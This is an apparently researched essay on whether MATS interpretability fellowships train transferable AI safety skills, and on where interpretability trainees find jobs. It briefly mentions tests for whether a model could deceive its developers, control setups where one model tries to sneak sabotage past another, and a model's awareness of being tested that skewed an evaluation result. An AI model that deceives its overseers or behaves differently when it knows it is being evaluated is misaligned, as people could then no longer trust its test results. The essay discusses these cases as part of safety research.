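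Training in writing depends more on the program than on the research subject, since MATS asked every fellow for a research plan and a closing talk. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Only 8% said MATS had made a publication much better.

A first interpretability project probably gives the least practice in choosing problems. Lists of open problems and worked exercises make the subject easy to start, but they also mean that beginners do not have to find their own question. Many fellows also work on a project that their mentor shaped or assigned.

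### How fellows and mentors rated the gains

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate themselves out of 10 at the start and end of the program. It also asked mentors to rate the fellows halfway through.

| Skill | Average change in fellows' self-rating | Average mentor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth of knowledge | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research judgment | +1.35 | 7.2 |
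| Theory of impact | +1.25 | 7.0 |

The depth question covered technical skills for the fellow's own research direction. For mechanistic interpretability, MATS's example was skill with TransformerLens. A fellow could therefore report a large gain in depth by mastering software that has no use in most evaluations. Breadth meant understanding what the major alignment organisations were working on, which fellows could learn from seminars and each other, whatever their project.

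The question about research judgment comes closest to measuring a general skill. A score of 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. The average gain was 1.35 points, a little under half the difference between those two scores.

None of these figures isolates the effect of interpretability projects. MATS did not publish the gains by subject, and around half of the cohort worked on something else. There was also no comparison group of similar people who spent the winter elsewhere. Some fellows rated themselves lower on depth or breadth at the end, which MATS thought might be noise or might mean they had discovered how little they had known. If the second explanation is right, they were judging themselves by a stricter standard at the end, and the before-and-after difference understates what they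 learned.

Mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought that 43 of them (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company and 9 could found a research organisation.

Later records suggest that the forecast about papers was too high, or at least that many fellows did not do what their mentors thought they could. MATS found that 75% of the 36 fellows who stayed for the extension had published results in some form, including forum posts and code. Conferences had accepted work from 57% of those who published, or about 43% of all 36. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, a 2026 MATS analysis, covers 51 people whose last round was that winter program or its extension. Two years after the program, about 33 of them (65%) had at least one recorded publication of any kind. Some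 of the others may have taken jobs where they had no reason to publish, and the records may have gaps.

Research on graduate education gives another reason to be cautious about ratings. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared science students' and supervisors' views of the students' skills with independent scores of the students' research proposals. In most categories, neither the students nor the supervisors agreed with the scores more often than chance. When a student and supervisor picked out the same skill, they disagreed about how good the student was at it in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring, despite having spent more time together by then.

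MATS's mentor ratings have a similar weakness. In later cohorts, mentors scored fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *MATS fellow selection* found that a single factor, overall quality, accounted for 60–70% of the variation in these scores. Mentors impressed by a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, so the ratings can't show which skills a project improved.

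The evidence on short courses is less favorable. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for Ph.D. students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) found no measurable benefit to life science students, although earlier studies had called such courses effective because participants liked them. Participants' ratings may therefore be a poor way to judge a bootcamp like ARENA. The study is less relevant to MATS, where fellows do months of supervised research. Biology students starting a PhD also differ from programmers learning to use language models.

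In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, which had 123 respondents, 32 said the program had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer. The written summary of the results says that alumni named skills less often than networks and credentials, but this is true only if the answers about résumés, connections and references are added together. Alumni chose whether to reply, and those with successful careers in the field were probably more likely to do so.

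### Careers that began in interpretability

The best argument for interpretability as a source of talent is that people who started there now do other safety work. Marius Hobbhahn is the most prominent of them. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he joined the winter 2022–23 cohort under Evan Hubinger and published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability, including one on double descent, in which a network's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the network or its training set grows.

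Apollo Research announced itself on 29 May 2023, with an agenda split between interpretability and evaluations of models' behaviour (Apollo Research, 2023). Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 the following month. In its first year, Apollo published three interpretability papers, while its evaluations team worked on tests for abilities a model would need to deceive its developers. Evaluations have since become its best-known work. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists OpenAI and Anthropic models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) include Apollo's tests.

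Hobbhahn appears to have transferred successfully from interpretability to evaluations, but he had learned to do research before he came to MATS. Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* lists two bachelor's degrees (2015–2018), a master's in machine learning (2018–2020) and a PhD (2020–2023). ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes a nine-month stipend of $30,103 from July 2022 for independent safety research alongside the PhD, and notes that he already had a good publishing record on the Alignment Forum.

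Hobbhahn has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His reason is that founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them see one another's work for months without committing to anything. He would presumably have benefited in the same way from a cohort of evaluations researchers.

Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort and stream, founded Timaeus to work on developmental interpretability. In the 2024 alumni survey, a founder of Timaeus thought a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organisation probably wouldn't exist in any form without MATS. PRISM Eval estimated that MATS had saved at least six months.

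When it was recruiting for summer 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows and said that around 10% of alumni, which would be roughly 45 people, had co-founded an AI safety organisation. It named Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. It did not say how many of the founders had trained in interpretability, and starting an organisation takes money, contacts and confidence as well as research skill.

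Daniel Tan's move away from mechanistic interpretability is a more direct test. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes going through Nanda's training phase for the summer 2024 program, where he and a partner used transcoders to extend a method for finding circuits. He later looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests and found little of interest. In January 2025 he was due to start at MATS again, this time with Owain Evans, who mostly tests how language models behave to study what they have learned.

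Tan thought his specific findings weren't very good, but that the work had taught him how messy a model's internals are and how far current theories fall short. He most enjoyed finding faults in other interpretability research, and he pointed out that this kind of criticism isn't exclusive to the field. He seems to have gained a scepticism that he could use in other research. He was less positive about choosing problems. After six months in the field, he still listed mediocre research taste among his weaknesses, along with poor self-management and too little mentorship, though he thought his biggest problem was motivation.

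Jay Bailey and Cody Rushing fit the same pattern. After Nanda's training, Bailey moved to evaluations and Rushing to control. Their moves show that people with an interpretability background can go into other work, but not that interpretability prepared them better than another subject would have. No one keeps a list of interpretability trainees who tried to move and failed.

### What interpretability and control streams look for

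Data from the selection of MATS fellows for summer 2026 complicate the case for transfer. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares how different kinds of streams chose among applicants. A language model scored applicants on several attributes using their application materials, and each stream then ranked the people it wanted. The analysis used logistic regression to estimate how each score was related to the odds that any stream of a given kind ranked the applicant.

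| Score | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | +0.46 | −0.43 |

Each number is the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher, with the other scores held constant. A coefficient of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2. If an applicant had a 7% chance of being ranked by an interpretability stream, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher would raise it to 19%, while the same increase in software engineering would leave it below 8%. For control streams, that increase in software engineering would raise a 9% chance to about 14%.

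Interpretability fellows differ from other fellows before they start, because interpretability mentors favour people who are already strong in mathematics and research. If those fellows later do well in control or evaluations, their original ability may explain it better than their training. They may also lack the software engineering skills that control mentors want, since interpretability streams give those skills little weight in admissions and their projects often require little software engineering.

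The analysis is inconsistent about how control streams weight mathematics. Its table shows a small positive weight (+0.15), but its written takeaways describe the weight as strongly negative. The table is probably right, because MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which summarises the same results, says that control streams value software engineering and soft skills and mentions no penalty for mathematics. The difference matters because a strongly negative weight would mean that control mentors avoided the kind of person interpretability streams prefer.

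The analysis is unsigned, but whoever produced it worked from MATS's internal application records. An AI assistant may have done some of the work, judging by notes in the wider collection such as one about an issue "saved to project memory", but this is unconfirmed. Either way, the numbers in the table are more trustworthy than the prose around it.

Each regression used about 330 applicants with complete scores, but interpretability streams had ranked at most 41 of them. The analysis gives no margins of error for the coefficients. It also leaves out the best-known interpretability stream, Nanda's, because he selects his fellows separately.

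Individual mentors don't always fit the averages. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* looks at how each stream ranked its choices. In Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream, people with higher mathematics scores ranked slightly lower. In the stream run by Hobbhahn, who once published on mechanistic interpretability, people with higher software engineering scores tended to rank higher. These streams ranked only eight and ten people, so either pattern could be chance.

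A larger problem is that mentors' preferences may not match what makes a fellow successful. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used application data to predict how mentors later rated the fellows they had accepted. The data explained 8% of the variation in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. (The text of the analysis gives the figure as below 25%, but its own results exceed that in two of the three cohorts.) Scores on a general programming test helped applicants get in but barely predicted their later ratings. Control mentors may therefore be overrating software engineering, though the weak relationship is partly to be expected because nearly everyone admitted can already program.

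One group in the 2026 data almost provides a direct test of transfer. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 23 of Nanda's trainees in the general selection. Their average score was about the same as that of the other applicants who reached the final stage on the empirical track, but streams ranked 57% of them, compared with 19% of that whole group. If mentors in other subjects ranked them, that would suggest Nanda's trainees had something valuable that the scores didn't measure. But the count may include Nanda's own rankings, so the 57% could mostly be people he had accepted himself. Separating his rankings from everyone else's would show which explanation is right, but any advantage could still reflect selection rather than training, because he had picked these trainees from a large pool before teaching them.

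### Whether another agenda would have taught the same skills

Working with a model's internals is the only skill on the DeepMind team's list that clearly requires interpretability. The team itself says that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability". Someone building an evaluation also has to form a hypothesis, rule out other explanations and ask whether a good score means what it seems to mean. Anyone who had trusted the original 0% result in the Sonnet 4.5 case would have learned to ask that question. Students can learn this from a control project too, though it takes more engineering because they have to build a setting in which one model might get sabotage past another.

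Much of what fellows learn may come from peers and mentors rather than from their research subject. In the 2024 alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability mentor, looks for applicants who know Python, have thought about how their research would reduce risk, and are conscientious enough to finish a project, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Applicants with these qualities would probably improve in any well-run stream.

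Interpretability projects therefore probably make people better at other safety research. The stronger claim, that they do so more effectively than other projects, is doubtful for engineering skills and unproven for other skills. It was easier to defend in 2022 or 2023, when interpretability had better exercises and tools than most of the alternatives. A student at that time might have learned less from a poorly supported project on control, even if control was in principle equally good for training researchers.

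MATS could test this by giving fellows, at the end of the program, a new version of the research taste test that summer 2026 applicants took. The original test was about as good as the central score at predicting which applicants streams would rank. Graders could mark the new version without knowing anyone's subject, and MATS could then compare improvement across streams. Fellows would have to take it under supervision, because some applicants cheated on the original. The comparison would be fairest among fellows whom both an interpretability stream and a stream in another subject had wanted, especially if MATS assigned some of them by lottery.

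## What jobs interpretability trainees find

Most MATS alumni whose careers have been tracked still work on AI safety, but many live on research grants or are doing PhDs rather than working at a safety organisation. The surveys don't report results separately for interpretability trainees, so the best evidence about their prospects comes from what employers say they need, where the interpretability teams are, and what happened to a cohort in which interpretability was the most common subject.

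### Iterators, amplifiers and connectors

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the staff that technical AI safety teams needed. It described researchers using three rough types:

- Iterators are good at running experiments. They work quickly, learn from each result and know what to try next. MATS gave Nanda and Anthropic's Chris Olah as examples.
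- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but they are most valuable as managers and communicators who help other people get more done.
- Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments and can open up new lines of research. Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, is one.

Employers' priorities depended mostly on their size:

| Who was hiring or funding | First priority | Second priority |
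|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Universities also mainly wanted iterators, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Most small organisations already had a connector, their founder, so they had little use for more and needed people to test the founder's ideas. One of the MATS staff who wrote up the interviews said a typical request was for 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

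An interpretability fellowship mostly trains iterators, since fellows spend their time running short experiments and deciding what to try next. Iterators were the type most employers wanted in 2024, but the large companies also required very strong software development skills. Interviewees warned that many developers would struggle in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Small interpretability experiments give fellows little practice working in large codebases.

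A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought MATS had understated the need for other kinds of staff. In April 2024, the team's top hiring priority was managers, and it said its recent work on large sparse autoencoders would have been impossible without research engineers. A MATS author replied that fellows who had worked on evaluations, demonstrations, oversight or control could become strong research engineers. Interpretability was not on that list, so Anthropic, one of the field's largest interpretability employers, may have found some of the engineers it needed among people trained in other subjects.

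The interviews also couldn't measure the need for people to found new organisations, because an organisation that doesn't exist yet can't advertise for its founder. One reader compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The low demand for connectors is therefore weak evidence about whether the field needs more of them.

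In January 2026, Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that most employers still wanted iterators, but he expected amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two, depending on how fast AI improved. He reasoned that AI coding agents lower the technical skill a researcher needs, which makes management the scarcer ability. If he is right, ten weeks of solo or paired experiments will prepare fellows less well for the job market than in 2024, unless they also learn to direct other people or teams of AI agents.

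### Where the interpretability jobs are

In 2024, Nanda told MATS's critics that Anthropic's team was clearly a fantastic option for interpretability fellows. He also recommended OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he worked. The main alternatives he could think of were Apollo Research and various university groups. He described the British and American government AI safety institutes as good employers for people in evaluations, which was nearly all the institutes worked on.

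Startups and nonprofits have since given trainees more choice, but most of them are small. Excluding Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce, the interpretability organisations in McAleese's 2025 count averaged between five and six staff. The MATS interpretability mentors Kidd named on The Cognitive Revolution were at DeepMind, Goodfire and two small research groups, Timaeus and Simplex. Mentors at such groups can hire fellows they have supervised for months, so a stream is also a long job trial.

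Even with these additions, there are few jobs compared with the number of trainees. Kidd cited McAleese's estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, the ten interpretability organisations McAleese counted, which had 122 staff, would add about 30 people in a year. MATS, which ran two cohorts a year, had about 28 fellows working on interpretability in the winter of 2023–24 alone. The comparison is rough because McAleese assigned all of an organisation's staff to one subject, and because it ignores vacancies left by departing staff. But universities and bootcamps also train people in interpretability, and many of the new posts go to experienced researchers.

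Some teams grow much faster than average. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling. Alignment science is separate from Anthropic's interpretability team, so an interpretability trainee might have to change subject, as Jay Bailey did when he moved into evaluations, to benefit from that growth.

### What the alumni surveys found

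In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The headline figure of 78% combines both groups, but only the first clearly had an employer.

Those 72 respondents were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni. The share of all alumni still working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't respond were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably somewhat below the survey's 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

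In the survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That is about 25 people, or 35% of respondents, if everyone in the first group gave details, and fewer otherwise. Thirty-nine percent said they would benefit from job recommendations. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful.

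On interpretability, MATS reported only that interest in mechanistic work was common among alumni who planned to stay in research. It did not give a number or compare these alumni's employment with anyone else's.

The next large survey was in the third quarter of 2025. Its written summary puts the share working at AI safety nonprofits or companies at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort. MATS suggested treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

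The table behind that summary is hard to believe. It covers 106 of the 123 respondents and implies that about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. At least 81 of the 106 would have to be in both groups. That overlap is possible if the survey counted companies like Anthropic as safety organisations, but four in five respondents would still have had to work at a handful of companies. A mistake in coding the answers seems more likely. The table also doesn't break down the results by research subject, and only ten of the people in it had last attended the winter 2023–24 program or its extension, too few to show how that interpretability-heavy cohort did.

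*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count by Christopher Clay, similarly found that about 80% of fellowship alumni were still working in AI safety. It examined 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay called the result directional rather than conclusive. He had no formal definition of AI safety work, used AI tools for part of the process, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

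The more dependable part of his study is the count of people who went on to another fellowship. About 11% of the whole group did, compared with 7% of those from MATS and 20% of those from ERA. A second fellowship can be a sensible step in a career change, but it can also mean that someone couldn't find a job after the first.

In January 2026, Kidd also said on The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of them were independent researchers with grants, which most people would not call a permanent job. The 2024 survey, Clay's count and Kidd's figure agree, which is good evidence that most alumni stay in the field for a while, but not that 80% of them find employers there.

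### The winter 2023–24 fellows five months after their extension

The closest evidence on interpretability trainees comes from the MATS cohort in which 44% of the research was on interpretability. After the main program, 36 fellows stayed for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. MATS followed up with them about five months later, and 18 replied.

| Situation in late 2024 | Share | Approximate number |
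|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No job or other paid position | 17% | 3 |
| Established organisation | 17% | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organisation | 6% | 1 |

Only one person in the fourth row was at a technical safety organisation. The new organisation was Decode Research, which makes tools for interpretability.

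Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, and several had tried, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was out of work. Plans to enter or continue a PhD worked out better, with two people getting their first choice.

This is much worse than mentors had predicted when they judged that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The follow-up came about nine months after the main program ended, so some offers may have arrived later. It also missed anyone who didn't need an extension because they had been hired straight after the main program. The 18 respondents may therefore have done worse in the job market than the cohort as a whole. MATS did not say how many of them had worked on interpretability.

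### Publications, funding and engineering experience

At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. MATS reported that the share had been 75% in the previous cohort. The number of fellows worried about publications rose during the earlier program but fell during the winter one. MATS thought the winter fellows had concentrated more on publishable projects and changed direction less often.

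Ten weeks is rarely long enough to finish a paper, and many fellows told MATS that the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could judge. Interpretability fellows had an advantage because the submission deadline for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability fell during the extension that year. The workshop was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. A workshop paper carries less weight than a main conference paper, but it gives a newcomer something to show an employer.

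Funding was the second most common obstacle, and more fellows named it at the end of the winter program than at the beginning. One possible reason is that fewer mentors hired their fellows right after this program than after the previous summer's. MATS also pointed out that fellows had just received a grant when they answered the first survey, so they were thinking less about money.

At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end, 82% felt confident. The Long-Term Future Fund still rejected some requests for extensions. Fellows' shortage of money was not due to an inability to write proposals, since better proposals don't increase the amount that funders have to give.

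Engineering experience became a bigger concern as fellows started looking for jobs. In a survey of 16 people near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried about their technical readiness. Some said leading labs ask for three to five years of experience in software or machine learning engineering. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location, a particular problem for people outside the United States because many of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the earlier survey, fellows had also mentioned coding interviews, references from senior researchers and, in one case, "getting past the resume screen".

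Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that people need a substantial piece of finished work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people employers trust. A good interpretability stream can provide the finished work and the references. Fellows who lack engineering experience may have to get it elsewhere. Kidd also thought that many people would do well to stay in academia until they had a PhD.

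### Whether good candidates still outnumber jobs

Marius Hobbhahn described the shortage of jobs in 2023, soon after he founded Apollo Research. Apollo had far more applicants than it could hire, and he thought the good ones from that hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had twice as many capable people as places, counting those who could contribute within a month, or 20 times as many, counting those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

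Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that he was biased because he had just started an organisation himself. He wanted funders to back more new groups, even very junior ones, because he thought little would be lost if half of them failed. Many of the people involved would otherwise have had no way to contribute.

By January 2026, hiring managers had money and clear needs but found it extremely hard to hire because applicants were not good enough, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution. He traced this to a shortage of managers. He said some people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A team in that position wants someone who can soon lead a project and supervise others, rather than another junior researcher who needs supervision, however talented.

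These accounts are compatible because Hobbhahn and the hiring managers applied different standards. Hobbhahn asked whether an applicant could do useful work after a few weeks or months. The managers Kidd spoke to asked whether an applicant was worth the management time, which is a harder standard to meet. A field can have too many people who meet the first standard but still lack people who meet the second. Most people leaving a first interpretability fellowship probably meet only the first.

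Kidd has written elsewhere that AI safety has a "highly elite" job market, with only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, and that a shortage of founders, grantmakers and people who build up the field limits its growth. People rejected by Google can apply to other large technology companies, but Kidd doubted that AI safety had a similar second tier. He thought the best options for many rejected applicants were a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job, though he recognised that this would disappoint people who expect very powerful AI soon. Competition is also fierce for jobs that need no research training. MATS, for example, hires about 2% of applicants for its operations roles.

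Hobbhahn's surplus has probably grown at the junior end. According to Kidd, MATS applications were rising by 40–70% a year while the field grew by 25%. At those rates, the number of MATS applications per job in the field would rise by 12–36% a year, or 40–150% over three years. Part of the increase may come from better advertising or weaker applicants, so the number of good candidates per job may not have risen as quickly.

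### Why fellows preferred Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI

Before the winter 2023–24 career fair, MATS asked fellows which organisations they would like to meet. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the top choices among the 23 who responded. The AI policy researcher who had pressed MATS to support more governance work found this striking. He suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government safety institute, at METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) or in a new organisation, and he asked whether the result reflected something about the program's culture.

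Kidd answered mainly that fellows wanted to continue their research, and that the leading teams in their subjects were at these companies. He added that starting an organisation was difficult because funding was hard to secure, and that the survey had asked only whom to invite to a fair. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, agreed. He argued that alignment teams at the large companies were good places for early-career researchers to learn engineering, and he was sceptical of inexperienced people founding organisations.

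The policy researcher replied that the causation could also be reversed. People might take up interpretability because they want to work at Anthropic or DeepMind, a sensible choice given that those companies are known for it. Another critic argued that funders had favoured the kind of research that large AI companies do, which attracted people likely to want jobs at those companies.

The fellows' research areas could explain much of the result. About three in five fellows worked on interpretability or on oversight and control, and Nanda thought that oversight research generally needed a lot of computing power and access to the best models. If these fellows named the strongest teams in their own area, the three companies would rank near the top even if prestige had no influence.

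However, MATS also reported that fellows at the summer 2023 career fair had favoured much the same types of organisation, apart from government institutes, which did not exist then. Evaluations made up more of that cohort's work, so if research subjects alone explained fellows' preferences, the cohort should have leaned more towards organisations that specialise in evaluations. The comparison is weak, because the career fair surveys were small and the large companies also do evaluations, but it suggests that those companies attracted people for other reasons as well.

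Pay could be one reason to prefer the large companies, and Kidd accepted that governance and policy jobs often have worse pay and conditions. But he thought METR and Apollo offered fairly good wages and a comparable status and work culture, so pay doesn't easily explain a preference for Anthropic over them. He also guessed that some people want to solve alignment themselves, and see evaluations and policy as leaving the hard part to someone else.

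MATS could distinguish between these explanations by publishing fellows' preferences broken down by research subject. If evaluations fellows mostly chose METR and the government institutes while interpretability fellows chose Anthropic and DeepMind, Kidd and Nanda would be largely right. If both groups chose the same three companies, prestige or pay would be a better explanation. A new survey would also be more informative than the old one, because interpretability fellows can now choose Goodfire, Transluce and several smaller groups that were just starting or did not exist when the winter cohort voted.

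## Whether too many trainees went into one research agenda

A shortage of jobs shows that interpretability has more trainees than employers have room for, but those trainees could still be doing the most useful work open to them. In terms of impact, a research agenda has too many trainees if the next one would reduce risk more by working on something else.

By this definition, interpretability could be oversupplied even if companies hired every trainee, because the same people might have prevented more harm by working on evaluations. If few trainees found jobs, that could be because funders were neglecting valuable work. The job market still matters, since someone who can't find a job will probably contribute little to any agenda.

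### An illustration with two agendas

Suppose that an agenda with n researchers is worth v × ln(n), where v stands for how valuable the agenda is and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the number of researchers then adds the same amount, so every new person adds a little less than the one before. The next person adds about v/n. The numbers here are invented:

| Agenda | Value (v) | Researchers (n) | What the next person adds |
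|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 3 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Smaller | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

The larger agenda is three times as valuable, but the next trainee should join the smaller one. If the larger agenda's v were 6 instead of 3, the next person there would add 0.06, and the trainee should join the larger agenda instead. The break-even v is 5 because the larger agenda has five times as many people. Nobody has measured v for interpretability or any other kind of safety research, and informed people disagree about it by much more than the difference between 3 and 6.

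A large share of researchers doesn't prove that an agenda has too many. Under this formula, the best split gives each agenda people in proportion to its v, which here means 90 and 30. The larger agenda would then have 75% of the researchers, compared with 83% now. Moving ten people to the smaller agenda would do slightly less good than recruiting two new people to it. But if the agenda with 100 people had a v of 1 and the agenda with 20 had a v of 3, switching to the best split would raise the total value by about 24%.

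The n in the formula counts everyone who works on an agenda, not just one program's trainees. Suppose 100 of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers worked on interpretability in early 2024, which is the 20% share McAleese's count gives for 2025. MATS's winter cohort then added about 28 people in interpretability and 35 in other subjects. If all of them stayed in those subjects, interpretability's share of the field rose from 20% to about 23%. MATS should have put every fellow that winter into interpretability if the ideal share was 30%, and none if it was 15%.

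The formula also assumes that the first few researchers achieve the most, but some agendas may need a great deal of work before they become useful. One researcher who replied to Segerie's essay thought that mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious goals to help with safety. By that standard, a good enough explanation of a model with a trillion parameters might fill 200,000 pages. If this is right, a hundred people might achieve very little, and the sensible number could be far higher or close to zero. The same researcher thought that studying models at a higher level, without explaining each part, could be useful with much less progress.

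Agendas can also make each other more valuable. Another reply argued that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, interpretability researchers had to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. If such cases are common, adding people to evaluations would make interpretability more valuable too.

People can also crowd into one part of an agenda. Suppose the larger agenda in the table has two equally valuable halves (v = 1.5 each), with 80 people in one and 20 in the other. The next person would add about 0.02 in the crowded half but 0.075 in the other, more than they would add in the smaller agenda. In 2023 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind was already less keen on projects that work out the circuit for a simple task by hand, because they all reused well-tested techniques. The beginners' tutorials made those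 projects the easiest to do. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that too large a fraction of interpretability researchers were trying to reverse engineer models completely, and that the field had focused too much on sparse autoencoders. An extra trainee could therefore have added much more by testing a neglected method than by finding another circuit.

### Segerie's argument

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Segerie argued that interpretability was taking too many junior researchers away from work where they could do more good in the same time. He accepted that some people should study it.

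He thought that whatever people wanted to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better by other means. To find out whether a model is deceptive, for example, he would test its behaviour or monitor its written reasoning. He also pointed out that at least half of the risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, don't directly involve deception, so they would remain even if interpretability were completely solved.

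Segerie suggested that people build benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, do the technical work that regulators need, study why alignment is hard, or make models more robust to attack. He also recommended public communication and wrote that Rob Miles and AI Explained, who make videos about AI, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined.

Segerie's most relevant evidence for trainees was a quote from Ngo's career advice. Ngo wrote that someone with no background in AI governance could plausibly advance knowledge of one of its topics within six months. His claim was about what one more person could add, since a beginner can quickly reach the edge of what is known when few people have studied a subject. But this was a prediction, and Segerie gave no examples of newcomers who had done it.

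Ngo replied that Segerie had listed these alternatives without arguing for them. He thought most research on coordination between companies and governments was shallow, because it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to do better in the long term. Segerie agreed that he had not made the positive case for governance and said he hoped to write it later. The essay therefore gives reasons to think v is low for interpretability but hardly any evidence about v for the alternatives, and the comparison needs both.

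The DeepMind researcher also objected that many of Segerie's criticisms would count equally against other methods of building aligned models, so it was unclear why he singled out interpretability. Segerie confirmed that he considered most alignment work less important than governance, and said he had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. A program that accepted his whole view would put governance first, rather than only moving fellows from interpretability to control. In 2023, however, MATS could find hardly any governance mentors.

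### Spreading bets

Segerie also argued that "not putting all your eggs in one basket" is more robust when nobody knows which research will work. MATS had a similar aim when it chose mentors.

Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to spread people out than it seems. If the larger agenda's v is equally likely to be 0 or 6, its average is 3, so the next person adds 0.03 in expectation, the same as if v were certain to be 3. The smaller agenda comes out ahead in the example because the larger one is more crowded.

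Uncertainty matters more if a program aims to avoid total failure. A funder might accept a lower average result for a better chance that at least one agenda works. Trying several agendas also shows which are promising, so people can switch to them later. Both are good reasons to keep supporting small agendas, but neither implies that every agenda should be the same size.

### Disappointed applicants

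One drawback of interpretability's popularity is that people rejected from its streams get discouraged, which Segerie called an important recent problem. If ten people prepare for one place, nine may spend months on skills that other mentors don't want.

Rejections are weak evidence of oversupply, however, because they show only that there are more applicants than places. They would be just as common if interpretability were the most valuable subject in the field and had too few mentors. Doubling the number of interpretability places would disappoint fewer applicants but put even more trainees into the agenda. The effect on impact depends on whether the rejected applicants could have done well elsewhere, and nobody has followed them.

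One of Segerie's readers thought that junior researchers chose interpretability because it was almost the only thing they could work on productively. The reader argued that the puzzles would help people learn technical skills even if the results were useless. Segerie replied that he had seen plenty of young researchers get nowhere in interpretability and that writing code isn't the same as being productive. He added that interpretability was only one of a dozen streams MATS already had. His reply shows that other options existed, but not that a typical beginner would have achieved more in them.

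### What Segerie changed his mind about

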